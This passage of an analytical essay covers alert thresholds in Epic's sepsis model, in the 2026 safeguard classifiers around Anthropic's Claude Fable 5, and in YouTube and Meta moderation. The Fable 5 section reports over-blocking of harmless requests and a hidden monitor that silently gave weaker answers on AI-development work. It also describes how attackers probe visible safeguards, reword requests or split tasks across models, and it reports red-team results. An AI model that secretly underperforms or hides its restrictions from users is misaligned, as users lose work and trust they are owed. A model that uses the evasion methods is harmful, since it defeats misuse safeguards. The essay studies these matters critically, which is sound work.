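It is less clear how many of the extra alerts were wrong. Finlayson, Subbaswamy, Singh and colleagues (2021) call them spurious in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* and say that the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model ranked patients about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19. The score may therefore have remained largely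 useful for ranking patients even though the threshold produced too many alerts to manage. Even correct alerts could have been unhelpful, since many hospitals' sepsis procedures assume a bacterial infection.

### When an alert changes the outcome

Once staff act on an alert, it becomes harder to tell whether the alert was right. Under the common Sepsis-3 definition, a patient has sepsis if organ function worsens around the time of a suspected infection. Researchers usually infer suspicion from orders in the patient's record for both antibiotics and a culture of blood or another body fluid. An alert can prompt staff to place both orders, which makes the patient more likely to meet the definition and the alert more likely to be counted as correct.

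Suppose 1,000 patients raise an alert, and 120 of them would meet the sepsis definition if nobody saw the alert. If the alert leads doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for another 100 patients whose organs are failing for other reasons, the records will show 220 cases and a precision of 22% instead of 12%. If early treatment instead prevents organ damage in 40 of the 120 patients, the records will show 80 cases and a precision of 8%, because those 40 correct alerts count as false alarms. When the alert misses a patient with sepsis and nobody treats them, the miss goes unrecorded because the patient doesn't count as a case.

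Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, when they tested the second version of Epic's model at four health systems that were already using it for alerts. They argue that the effect was probably small, because the share of patients with sepsis did not change after the switch from the first version. But the first version had also been raising alerts, so the earlier figures could contain the same distortion.

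Hiding the scores from staff, as in Anthropic's shadow deployment, avoids the problem. Finlayson and colleagues recommend that hospitals consider such a silent run before using a model in a new setting.

### When the score follows the doctors

The score may also rise only after clinicians suspect sepsis, and a silent run does not solve this problem. Epic's first version used antibiotic orders as an input, so a doctor who orders antibiotics for a suspected infection can raise the patient's score. If the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis an hour later, the model appears to have predicted it.

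Kamran and colleagues tested for this in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They took the highest score in each stay, first using all the scores, then only those from before the patient met the definition of sepsis. They then also excluded scores recorded after the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, which builds up in the blood during sepsis.

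| Scores used | Area under ROC curve | Cases caught at 6 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the definition was met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first sign of suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The ranking in the last row is no better than chance. This matters because in 85% of cases, clinicians had acted before the patient met the definition.

The fall is probably not all due to copying from clinicians, because less is also known about a patient early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores and medical history but no clinicians' orders. Its area under the curve also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The earlier cutoff could therefore account for more than half of the fall in Epic's model. Either way, the result is bad for the alert, which is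 meant to warn staff early.

In data from Houston, Ostermayer and colleagues found that half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. Precision was 31% when counting an alert as correct if the patient had sepsis at any time during the visit, but under 8% if the sepsis had to begin within six hours after the alert.

### The revised model

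Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a more flexible method that combines many decision trees, and Epic trained it on the Sepsis-3 definition instead of billing codes. Hospitals can also retrain it on their own patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used it, according to Wong and colleagues, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

Their 2026 study covered 227,091 hospital visits and stays. The new version's area under the ROC curve was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one on the same patients. With thresholds set so each version caught 60% of cases, precision was 13 to 26% for the new version and 7 to 14% for the old one.

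The new version also seems to depend less on clinicians' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, its area fell by at most 0.03. Dutta and colleagues ran a locally trained copy silently on 198,494 visits and stays in Massachusetts and report no significant loss before treatment. But under the Sepsis-3 definition, the area fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate order, which is harder to reconcile with that finding.

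### Borrowing a threshold from another hospital

All four health systems in the 2026 study had retrained the model on their own patients, but they needed very different thresholds to catch 60% of the cases.

| Health system | Threshold | Precision | False positive rate | Share of all cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 13% | 17% | 42% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% | 12% | 51% |
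| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 37 | 25% | 6% | 54% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 35 | 20% | 4% | 48% |

Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its cases if it used Emory's threshold of 37. Emory would get many more false alarms with Michigan's threshold of 14. The last column is below 60% because the model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. Wong and colleagues therefore left out the 10 to 30% of cases in which patients developed sepsis during that hour and before a blood count was available.

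Hospitals differ in how sick their patients are and how long those patients stay. The median patient received 93 scores at Michigan but 11 at MetroHealth. A longer stay produces more scores, so a patient without sepsis has more chances to trigger a false alarm, just as a longer chatbot reply does.

The best threshold can also vary within a health system. Dutta and colleagues found that the threshold that best balanced the two error rates was 9 for all patients but 18 for those admitted through the emergency department. Sepsis occurred in 2.9% of visits and stays, so giving the two rates equal weight treats one missed case as equivalent to about 33 false alarms. The researchers also warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. Precision did not exceed 50% at any threshold.

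Epic suggests that hospitals that have not retrained the new version of its sepsis model start their evaluation at a threshold of 25. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tried it silently on 31,951 visits and stays at three hospitals near Boston. Judged once per stay, the model caught 62% of sepsis cases, raised six false alarms for every correct one, and had an area under the ROC curve of 0.86.

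This method overstates the model's performance because it doesn't count false alarms raised more than eight hours before sepsis began in patients who developed it. Patients without sepsis also stayed for a median of only 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with it, so the model had little time to raise a false alarm for them. Tuttle and colleagues therefore also checked every hour whether a recent score had reached 25 and whether sepsis followed within eight hours. On this measure, there were 24 false alarms for every correct one, and the average area fell to 0.62.

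Many hospitals let staff mute a patient's alerts for several hours to reduce the burden of responding to them. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute after each alert, the area under the curve fell further, to 0.53, close to chance. They suggest that patients who later develop sepsis often trigger false alarms early, and the mute then blocks the alert that would have come in time.

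## Claude Fable 5: a wide safety margin and its revisions in 2026

Anthropic released the language model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It sets the thresholds of the monitors around the model, and users cannot change them, whereas hospitals could change the threshold of Epic's sepsis alert if it did not suit their patients. The monitors at first blocked many harmless requests, and Anthropic had revised them several times by November, usually with a public explanation.

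Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to a small group of vetted organisations. In its launch announcement, Anthropic warned that the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws could cause serious damage if misused. It therefore released the public version with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a competing model. These extended the earlier Constitutional Classifiers, which covered a narrow set of questions about weapons, and flagged most requests about biology and chemistry.

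### A weaker model instead of a refusal

When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's apps, a weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers it and the user sees a notice. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get this fallback only if they set it up, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5. Otherwise, a flagged request fails and the software receives a reason.

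A fallback costs an innocent user less than a refusal, which changes the best threshold. Let c be the cost of sending a harmless request to the weaker model, and let H_strong and H_weak be the harm done if the stronger or the weaker model answers a harmful one. If q is the probability that a request is harmful, flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − q) × c + q × H_weak, and letting it pass has an expected cost of q × H_strong. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

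q ≥ c / (c + H_strong − H_weak).

Suppose a harmful answer from the stronger model does 1,000 units of harm and a refusal does 1. If the monitor refuses flagged requests outright, the threshold is about 0.001, as in the earlier example. Now suppose the monitor sends flagged requests to a weaker model instead. If this does only 0.1 units of harm to an innocent user, and a harmful answer from the weaker model does 200, the threshold drops to about 0.000125. The operator should then flag any request with at least a one in 8,000 chance of being harmful. But if the weaker model would do as much harm as the stronger one, the threshold rises to 1 and there is no reason to flag anything.

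Fallbacks can noticeably worsen results for some users. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself on the benchmark *Agents' Last Exam*, while Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of the tasks that the safeguards diverted to it. The overall pass rate was 22.0%. If that figure is a simple average, the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the safeguards cut Fable 5's accuracy from 93% to 56%. This drop suggests that the flagged questions got no answer, since Opus 4.8 would have answered many of them correctly. In that case, the classifiers blocked roughly 40% of the questions.

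### What "under 5% of sessions" measures

Anthropic said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they fired in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. It is tempting to compare this with the 0.05% for the last Constitutional Classifiers and conclude that the new monitors flagged up to a hundred times as much. But the older figure is a share of queries, and a session can contain many queries. If each of the n requests in a session has the same independent chance f of a flag, then

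share of sessions with at least one flag = 1 − (1 − f)^n.

| Requests per session | Flag rate per request that gives 5% of sessions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 1.0% |
| 20 | 0.26% |
| 100 | 0.05% |

Flags also cluster, because someone who asks one question about network security will probably ask another. If flagged sessions were as long as the others and half the requests in them raised a flag, a 5% flag rate per session would equal a 2.5% flag rate per request, regardless of session length. Converting between the two rates therefore requires data on session length and on how flags are distributed across sessions.

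Even a count of flagged requests can understate the effect on users. In the current apps, a conversation stays on the weaker model after a fallback until the user switches back, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. One flag can lead to fifty replies from that model. If the user switches back, the original request remains in the conversation and may trigger the classifier again.

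An average over all sessions also hides differences between users. A novelist might never see a fallback, while a biologist could hardly use Fable 5 for work at all. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, praised the model but called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

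### The safety margin

Anthropic expected complaints of this kind because it had chosen to block requests it considered probably harmless. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic calls these requests the safety margin and says it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so a request had to look very clearly safe to pass.

A safety margin compensates for disguised requests as well as ordinary classifier errors. Suppose a harmful request scores 6 on a log-odds scale, and an attacker rewords it to lower the score by 4. With a threshold of 3, the monitor catches the original request but misses the disguised one, which scores 2. With a threshold of 1, it catches both but also flags every harmless request scoring between 1 and 3. A disguise that lowered the score by 6 would get past either threshold.

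The margin also limits what an attacker gains by lowering scores only slightly, because the requests this unblocks come from inside the margin and are mostly harmless. Anthropic put all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June in this minor class, which it distinguishes from universal jailbreaks and from narrow ones that unblock one specific harmful behaviour. The number of jailbreaks is therefore a poor guide to the miss rate for serious harm, and Anthropic's own judgement of severity matters a great deal.

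For cybersecurity, Anthropic later published the four categories that its classifiers learn to tell apart.

| Category | Examples | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised break-in attempts), writing exploits, finding flaws that other models cannot | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
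| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as part of the margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, responding to incidents | Allow, and treat any block as a probable false positive |

The intended boundary was therefore between high-risk and low-risk dual use, but Anthropic set the actual threshold lower, inside the low-risk category. Most disputes about Fable 5's cyber safeguards concern the two middle categories.

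Whether high-risk work is legitimate or criminal often depends on who is doing it and with whose permission. A hired security tester and a criminal hacker can send identical text, which gets the same score, so no threshold can separate them. Anthropic instead runs verification programmes that give vetted professionals more permissive safeguards. This also affects the error rates, because blocking an unverified hired tester is correct under Anthropic's rules, although the tester would call it a false alarm.

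The line between the middle categories also depends on what other widely available models can do. Finding a software flaw counts as high-risk if no other such model can find it and as low-risk if several can. A competitor's release can therefore turn a correct block into a false positive, even if the request, its score and the threshold stay the same. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity works the same way. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software, would have rated as serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but would rate zero today because every scanner detects it.

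### Hidden monitors and visible ones

Fable 5 launched with another monitor, which looked for work on developing frontier AI models, such as the systems used to train large language models. When the monitor detected such work, Fable 5 gave a weaker answer without telling the user. Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards. It estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Goldman reports that a backlash began within hours. Anthropic apologised the next day and said it would make the safeguard visible, with flagged requests falling back to Opus 4.8 as they did under the other monitors.

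*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that users can probe visible safeguards. An attacker can tell from a visible block or a normal answer whether a wording scored above or below the threshold, and can use these results to look for the boundary. The operator therefore needs either a robust classifier, which takes time to build, or a wider margin. A hidden monitor does not reveal these results. Anthropic said that it could therefore target the hidden safeguard more narrowly and ship it quickly with very few false positives.

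The reasoning is sound but limited, because hiding a monitor does not completely remove the signal. A developer who suspects a weakened answer can run the code or ask another model the same question. Hiding the monitor also makes each false flag more harmful, because users who see no fallback don't know to rephrase the request or go elsewhere, and may build on a weakened answer for weeks. On a service with a million requests a day, 0.03% is only 300 requests, but anyone who got a poor answer on a related subject would have had to wonder whether it was deliberate.

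Nathan Lambert, who works on open AI models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the restriction "shockingly hostile", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, feared that it would hold back people who use AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, is less critical of the visible filters for cybersecurity and biology. It says they seem quite sensitive and can be frustrating, but that Anthropic is within its rights to use them.

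Disclosure answered only some of these objections. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic would use its top model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, and that complaint still applies when the block is visible. Willison, a software developer, welcomed the reversal but would have preferred that Anthropic drop this category of refusals.

Later evidence also weakens the case for hiding the monitor. Anthropic warned in June that the change might bring more false positives while it refined the classifiers. But Anthropic's help page reported that by September the classifiers for biology, distillation and AI development had the lowest false positive rates of any category. A visible monitor on AI development evidently did not need an especially wide margin for long. These rates don't show how many of the targeted requests get past the monitor.

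Visible fallbacks also help the operator find false positives, because users can report the fallbacks that seem wrong, and Anthropic asks them to. A user who benefits from a miss has little reason to report it, so the operator needs a record of what passed to look for misses. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its most capable models, including traffic from business customers, and deleting it after 30 days in almost all cases. It uses the records to detect new attacks, including ones spread over many requests, and to identify false positives. The company promises not to train new models on this data and logs all human access to it.

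In the running example, a month of traffic would contain about 30 million outputs, of which the monitor would have wrongly passed about 150. Staff could not find these by reading at random, but they could run an improved classifier over the stored traffic and check what it flags. Before releasing a new version, they could also count how many harmless requests it would block. The deletion date limits this work, because if an attack method is discovered after two months, few records of its early use will remain.

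### The bypass and the July classifier

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

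Anthropic responded that the researchers had reached into the safety margin but not past it. In its tests, weaker models such as Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration. In the fallback formula, H_strong − H_weak was therefore close to zero for these requests, so blocking them would have prevented almost no harm. This answers the report well, but it is weaker evidence about what the same method might have achieved on harder vulnerabilities that weaker models could not have found.

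The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier trained to catch the reported technique. Anthropic said that the classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, and that the remaining answers might contain some information but not enough detail to help an attacker. According to Anthropic, government researchers who tested the old and new safeguards agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

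The 99% applies to one technique that the developers already knew about when they trained the classifier. An attacker would try others, so the figure should not be read as the monitor's recall. Even against that technique, a miss rate of exactly 1% would give an attacker an even chance of at least one success in 69 independent attempts.

Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure for the increase.

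### Moving a threshold and retraining a classifier

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff later rewrote the rules in the classifier's constitution and spelled out harmless uses in detail. They asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the update of 7 August cut biology fallbacks by about 85%.

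Users could now ask Fable 5 about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork with far fewer interruptions, and health professionals could get more help with clinical tasks. Requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to another model, by then the newer Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

An operator can reduce false positives in three ways. Raising the threshold leaves the scores unchanged, so it removes false positives only by accepting more misses. Retraining changes the scores and can reduce both errors, because the classifier may learn to separate requests it used to confuse. Retraining can also make one error worse, as it did in July. Finally, the operator can change the rules to permit requests it used to block on purpose. False positives under the new rules can then fall without any improvement in the classifier.

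A count of fallbacks is not enough to determine which of these happened. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 10,000 biology requests include 100 that the classifier should catch.

| Version | Caught, of 100 | Harmless requests flagged, of 9,900 | Total fallbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old classifier, low threshold | 99 | 6,001 | 6,100 |
| Old classifier, higher threshold | 80 | 835 | 915 |
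| Retrained classifier | 99 | 816 | 915 |

Raising the threshold and retraining both cut fallbacks by 85%, and users would hardly notice a difference between them. But raising the threshold increases misses from 1 to 20, while retraining leaves them at 1.

Anthropic's August update involved retraining and new rules. The company's diagram also shows the classifier's boundary moving towards the dangerous requests, which means a narrower safety margin. Anthropic attributes the move to a classifier that is better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, and says it verified that the new version would "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. However, confirming that safety did not suffer would require both versions' miss rates on the same harmful requests, with and without disguises, and the announcement gives neither rate.

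Biology fallbacks fell by 85% after the update. If traffic stayed the same and the new classifier still catches every request that the launch classifier rightly caught, those requests made up at most 15% of the old fallbacks. The other flags, at least 85% of the total, were false positives under the revised rules. If the true share of false positives was lower, the update must have let some harmful or dual-use requests through.

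### Fable 5.1

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September and again changed the rules as well as the classifier. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 explains that any user may have the model search source code for vulnerabilities. The classifiers still block the same search in compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which companies usually distribute software. Defenders normally have their own source code, while attackers often have only the compiled program, so the form of the file is some evidence of whether a defender or an attacker is asking.

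Fable 5.1 was also better at cyberattacks, so Anthropic chose a wider safety margin, but it expected significantly fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. A wider margin alone would have increased false positives, so the expected reduction must come from the new rules, better classifier scores, or both. Fable 5.1 still flagged more than Opus 5, a less capable model with a narrower margin.

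This time Anthropic published some evidence on misses: the classifiers flagged essentially every example in its own collection of harmful cyber requests. That rules out a gross failure, but a test on which a classifier already gets full marks can't show whether it has improved, and the examples may be easier than what attackers send. To measure false positives, staff sampled cyber-related traffic from two older models and had a language model select the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked far fewer of these than Fable 5. Staff drew the sample of vulnerability searches from traffic that their monitoring probes had flagged, so it could not include requests the probes had missed.

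Tests with active attackers give a better idea of the margin's value. In one, an automated attacker could make up to 400 calls to the model per task and return to an earlier point whenever the classifiers blocked it. Anthropic found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5. Gray Swan, a security company, ran an automated attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions and got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. Zero successes on 100 harmful questions is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%.

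Testers at Trajectory Labs, an outside company, sent more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours without getting a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions they got one after a weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic's policy permitted the individual requests that Fable 5.1 answered, and the classifiers blocked requests that stated the real objective. A monitor that scores each exchange separately can therefore apply the policy correctly every time and still allow requests that together contribute to a harmful result. Lowering the threshold enough to prevent this would also block a lot of ordinary defensive work. Anthropic considers these cases minor because it expects weaker models to produce similar results on their own.

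### Fable 5.2 and the November pause

Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing across three of Anthropic's products. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If these two categories account for nearly all blocks, cybersecurity made up roughly three-quarters of them before the change, because 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%.

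Fable 5.1 had used the same biology safeguards as Fable 5, so the two biology cuts can be combined. If 15% of the original fallbacks remained after August and 60% of those remained after November, about 9% of the launch level was left. This figure is rough because the tests used different traffic. The number of blocks can also fall without any change to the classifier, because biologists who have learned that Fable 5 will not help them may stop asking.

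Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as the previous version's. If so, the large fall in blocks is what successful retraining should produce, but readers cannot confirm the robustness claim from the number of blocks, for the same reason as in August.

Blocks are still common in some fields. On its current help page, Anthropic tells users to expect high fallback rates on cybersecurity work and advises against using Fable models for professional biology. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a fallback. Requests that try to extract the model's hidden reasoning get no fallback.

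The help page says that Anthropic also discourages attackers without changing a threshold, by charging for some requests that its classifiers block before the model has written anything. This makes thousands of attempts more expensive. Anthropic does this only for biology, distillation and AI development, where its false positive rates are lowest. It does not charge for cybersecurity blocks, presumably because too many users would be paying for false positives.

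On 30 November, three weeks after the release of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of misuse depends on which safeguards developers build and how they test them. A more capable model makes each miss more harmful, which lowers the best threshold, so more harmless requests score above it. In June, Anthropic had accepted more false positives to release Fable 5 sooner, but it decided to wait for better classifiers before releasing its next models.

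## YouTube and Meta: what happened when removal thresholds moved

Large social media platforms set several thresholds on one score. They automatically remove posts that score very high, may send posts that score somewhat lower to a human reviewer or show them to fewer people, and leave the rest up. YouTube in 2020 and Meta in 2025 moved their removal thresholds in opposite directions, and both published figures on what followed.

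### Reviewers and the middle thresholds

Meta's *DSA Transparency Report* (2024) describes the tiers on Facebook. When the company's software is confident enough that a post breaks the rules, it typically removes the post or demotes it (shows it to fewer people). The software also picks posts for human review based on how severe the violation would be, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. X's *DSA Transparency Report* describes a similar split, in which a model's past accuracy helps decide whether its flags lead to automatic action or human review.

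A platform can set the removal threshold by weighing the two kinds of error, but the review threshold also depends on staffing. If reviewers can read 20,000 posts a day, the platform can send them only the 20,000 most urgent posts below the removal threshold. If a news event doubles the number of suspicious posts, the review threshold has to rise, even though none of the posts has become less harmful.

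Suppose 10,000 posts a day score above the removal threshold, 500 of them harmless. The next 20,000 go to reviewers, who remove only the 8,000 harmful ones. Then three-quarters of the reviewers have to stay home. The others read the 5,000 highest-scoring of those 20,000 posts and find 3,000 harmful ones. The platform can either leave the remaining 15,000 up or remove them all unread.

| Policy | Posts removed | Wrongly removed | Harmful posts left up from the review band |
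|---|---|---|---|
| Full staffing | 18,000 | 500 | 0 |
| Leave unread posts up | 13,000 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Remove unread posts | 28,000 | 10,500 | 0 |

Removing the unread posts in effect lowers the removal threshold to the bottom of the review band. It is the better choice if leaving up a harmful post is more than twice as bad as removing a harmless one.

### YouTube in spring 2020

YouTube explains in *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) that when the pandemic kept its reviewers at home, it could have limited enforcement to what the remaining reviewers could handle. This would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos up. The company chose instead to "cast a wider net" because its priority was protecting its community. It knowingly accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, and removals in these areas more than tripled. The removed videos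 included dares and challenges that people had posted innocently.

The Jakarta Post's *YouTube video removals soar as software enforces rules* (2020) reports that YouTube removed 11.4 million videos in the second quarter, nearly double the first quarter's total. YouTube's own post says the total more than doubled. The appeal figures below come from that post and TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*.

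| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | about 6 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Reinstated, as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstated, as a share of removals | about 0.7% | 1.4% |

By September YouTube planned to rely more on human reviewers again, according to Taiwan FactCheck Center's *AI執法過當 YouTube擬重增人工審查比重* (2020). YouTube's product chief, Neal Mohan, still defended the software, pointing out that over 70% of the removed videos had fewer than ten views.

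The figures are consistent with a fall in precision, but they don't show how large it was. In a normal quarter, YouTube's reviewers clear millions of videos that the software has flagged. If the company removed just one million such videos without review that spring, the 161,000 reinstatements corrected at most a sixth of those mistakes. The mistakes were also harder to count without reviewers, whose decisions normally provide a check on the software.

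### Why appeals are a biased measure

Users appealed fewer than 3% of the removals, and half of those appeals succeeded. The share of all removals that were wrong could therefore be anywhere from 1.4%, if every removal that nobody appealed was correct, to 98.6%, if every one of them was a mistake. Narrowing that range requires assumptions about who appeals.

Let w be the share of removals that are wrong, a the chance that the user appeals a wrongful removal, and g the chance that the appeal succeeds. If the platform never restores a video it was right to remove, then

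reinstated share of removals = w × a × g.

If 10% of removals were wrong, 20% of those users appealed and 70% of their appeals succeeded, the reinstated share would be 1.4%. It would also be 1.4% if 5% of removals were wrong and 40% of those users appealed, with the same success rate. A change in the share could therefore come from a change in accuracy or in users' willingness to appeal. YouTube probably made creators less willing to appeal in 2020, when it mostly stopped giving strikes, which count against a creator's account, for videos it removed without human review. Creators then had less to gain from an appeal.

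How often users appeal also varies by subject. In the first half of 2025, Facebook users in the EU filed about 4 appeals for every 100 spam removals and 23 for every 100 removals for bullying and harassment, according to counts in Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). If a platform starts removing more spam, its overall reinstatement rate can fall even if its accuracy on each subject stays the same.

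Reinstatements can also overstate errors, because a platform may restore a post that did break its rules. Meta warns that this happens and that some errors do not lead to restoration, and it calls its overturn rate only "directionally approximate".

Outside reviewers see an even more selected group of cases. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. Independent dispute bodies sided against the platform in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025, but they had reviewed only about 1,800 disputes. Users who take a dispute that far probably have stronger cases than most.

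Complaints can also reveal misses. Facebook users in the EU complained 1.9 million times in that half-year about posts that Meta had left up after a report, and Meta then removed about 190,000 items. However, complaints reveal only the harmful posts that somebody objected to.

### Meta's change in January 2025

Meta moved in the other direction in January 2025, when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced in *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes* (Zuckerberg, 2025) that its filters would need much higher confidence before taking down a post. The filters would look only for illegal content and severe violations, and Meta would act on lesser violations only after a user reported the post. Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta would catch less of the harmful content as a result. *Meta is rolling back hate speech rules along with fact-checking* (Ortutay, 2025) reports that Meta also loosened its rules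 on hate speech and announced an end to its fact-checking programme.

Meta's EU reports give counts from before and after the announcement. The table compares Facebook removals in April–September 2024 with those in January–June 2025. The first two rows combine categories that Meta later merged, so the figures in those rows are only roughly comparable.

| Category | Automated, 2024 | Automated, 2025 | Change | Other removals, 2024 | Other removals, 2025 |
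|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child exploitation and nudity | 314,000 | 291,000 | −8% | 167,000 | 87,000 |
| Terrorism and organised hate | 418,000 | 362,000 | −13% | 66,000 | 149,000 |
| Hate speech | 949,000 | 453,000 | −52% | 202,000 | 470,000 |
| Bullying and harassment | 508,000 | 199,000 | −61% | 407,000 | 1,156,000 |
| Violence and incitement | 426,000 | 76,000 | −82% | 140,000 | 607,000 |

Automated removals fell only slightly in the first two categories, which Meta treats as severe, and by more than half in the other three. A general change in traffic would probably have affected all five, so this is fairly good evidence that Meta did what it announced. The figures don't show whether Meta raised its thresholds or stopped scanning for lesser violations, and Meta had also changed its hate speech rules.

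More surprisingly, the last two columns show that total removals for bullying and for violence rose, because removals that Meta did not count as automated increased by more than automated ones fell. Reviewers may have taken over much of the work, or Meta may have changed how it counts automation. Its counts are not always consistent. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) found in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* that Meta's later reports described extensive automated moderation, although the company had labelled no decisions in the EU's public database as fully automated.

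Facebook's total removals of ordinary posts in the EU fell from 49.4 million to 23.8 million, but this drop is weak evidence about the thresholds for any of these harms. About 36 million of the 2024 removals were for violations that Meta did not list by category. Removals mostly rose in the categories it did list.

Meta cut demotions even more sharply, from 5.6 million to 285,000 for violent and graphic content and from 311,000 to about 2,100 for bullying. The old demotion threshold had probably been too low, since Meta had lifted 89% of the demotions for violent content that users appealed in 2024. However, Meta also demotes posts that don't break its rules, so lifting a demotion does not prove that the score was wrong.

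The EU figures are mixed on whether removals became more accurate. The share of automated actions on Facebook and Instagram that Meta later reversed fell from 7.47% to 4.1%. But for ordinary Facebook posts, the share of removal appeals that succeeded rose from 25% to 35%, and the share of removed posts that were restored rose from 1.8% to 3.3% overall and from 3.5% to 7.6% for nudity. The reversal rate covers both platforms and possibly more kinds of action, so improvements elsewhere could explain its fall. The increases for Facebook posts could also reflect Meta becoming more willing to grant appeals.

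### What the later reports show

Meta's global reports give two main measures, the precision of its removals and the prevalence of content that breaks the rules. Prevalence, which Meta estimates from labelled samples, is the share of views that go to such content.

| Period | Mistakes | Exceptions to steady prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | Halved in the US | Violent content and bullying rose on Facebook |
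| April–June 2025 | Down more than 75% in the US since the effort began | |
| July–September 2025 | Precision above 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram | Nudity and violent content rose on both, bullying on Facebook |
| October–December 2025 | Steady, apart from a bug that briefly more than doubled false positives | Violent content fell on Facebook; nudity rose on Instagram |
| January–June 2026 | Precision about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram | Nudity fell on Facebook; violent content rose on both |

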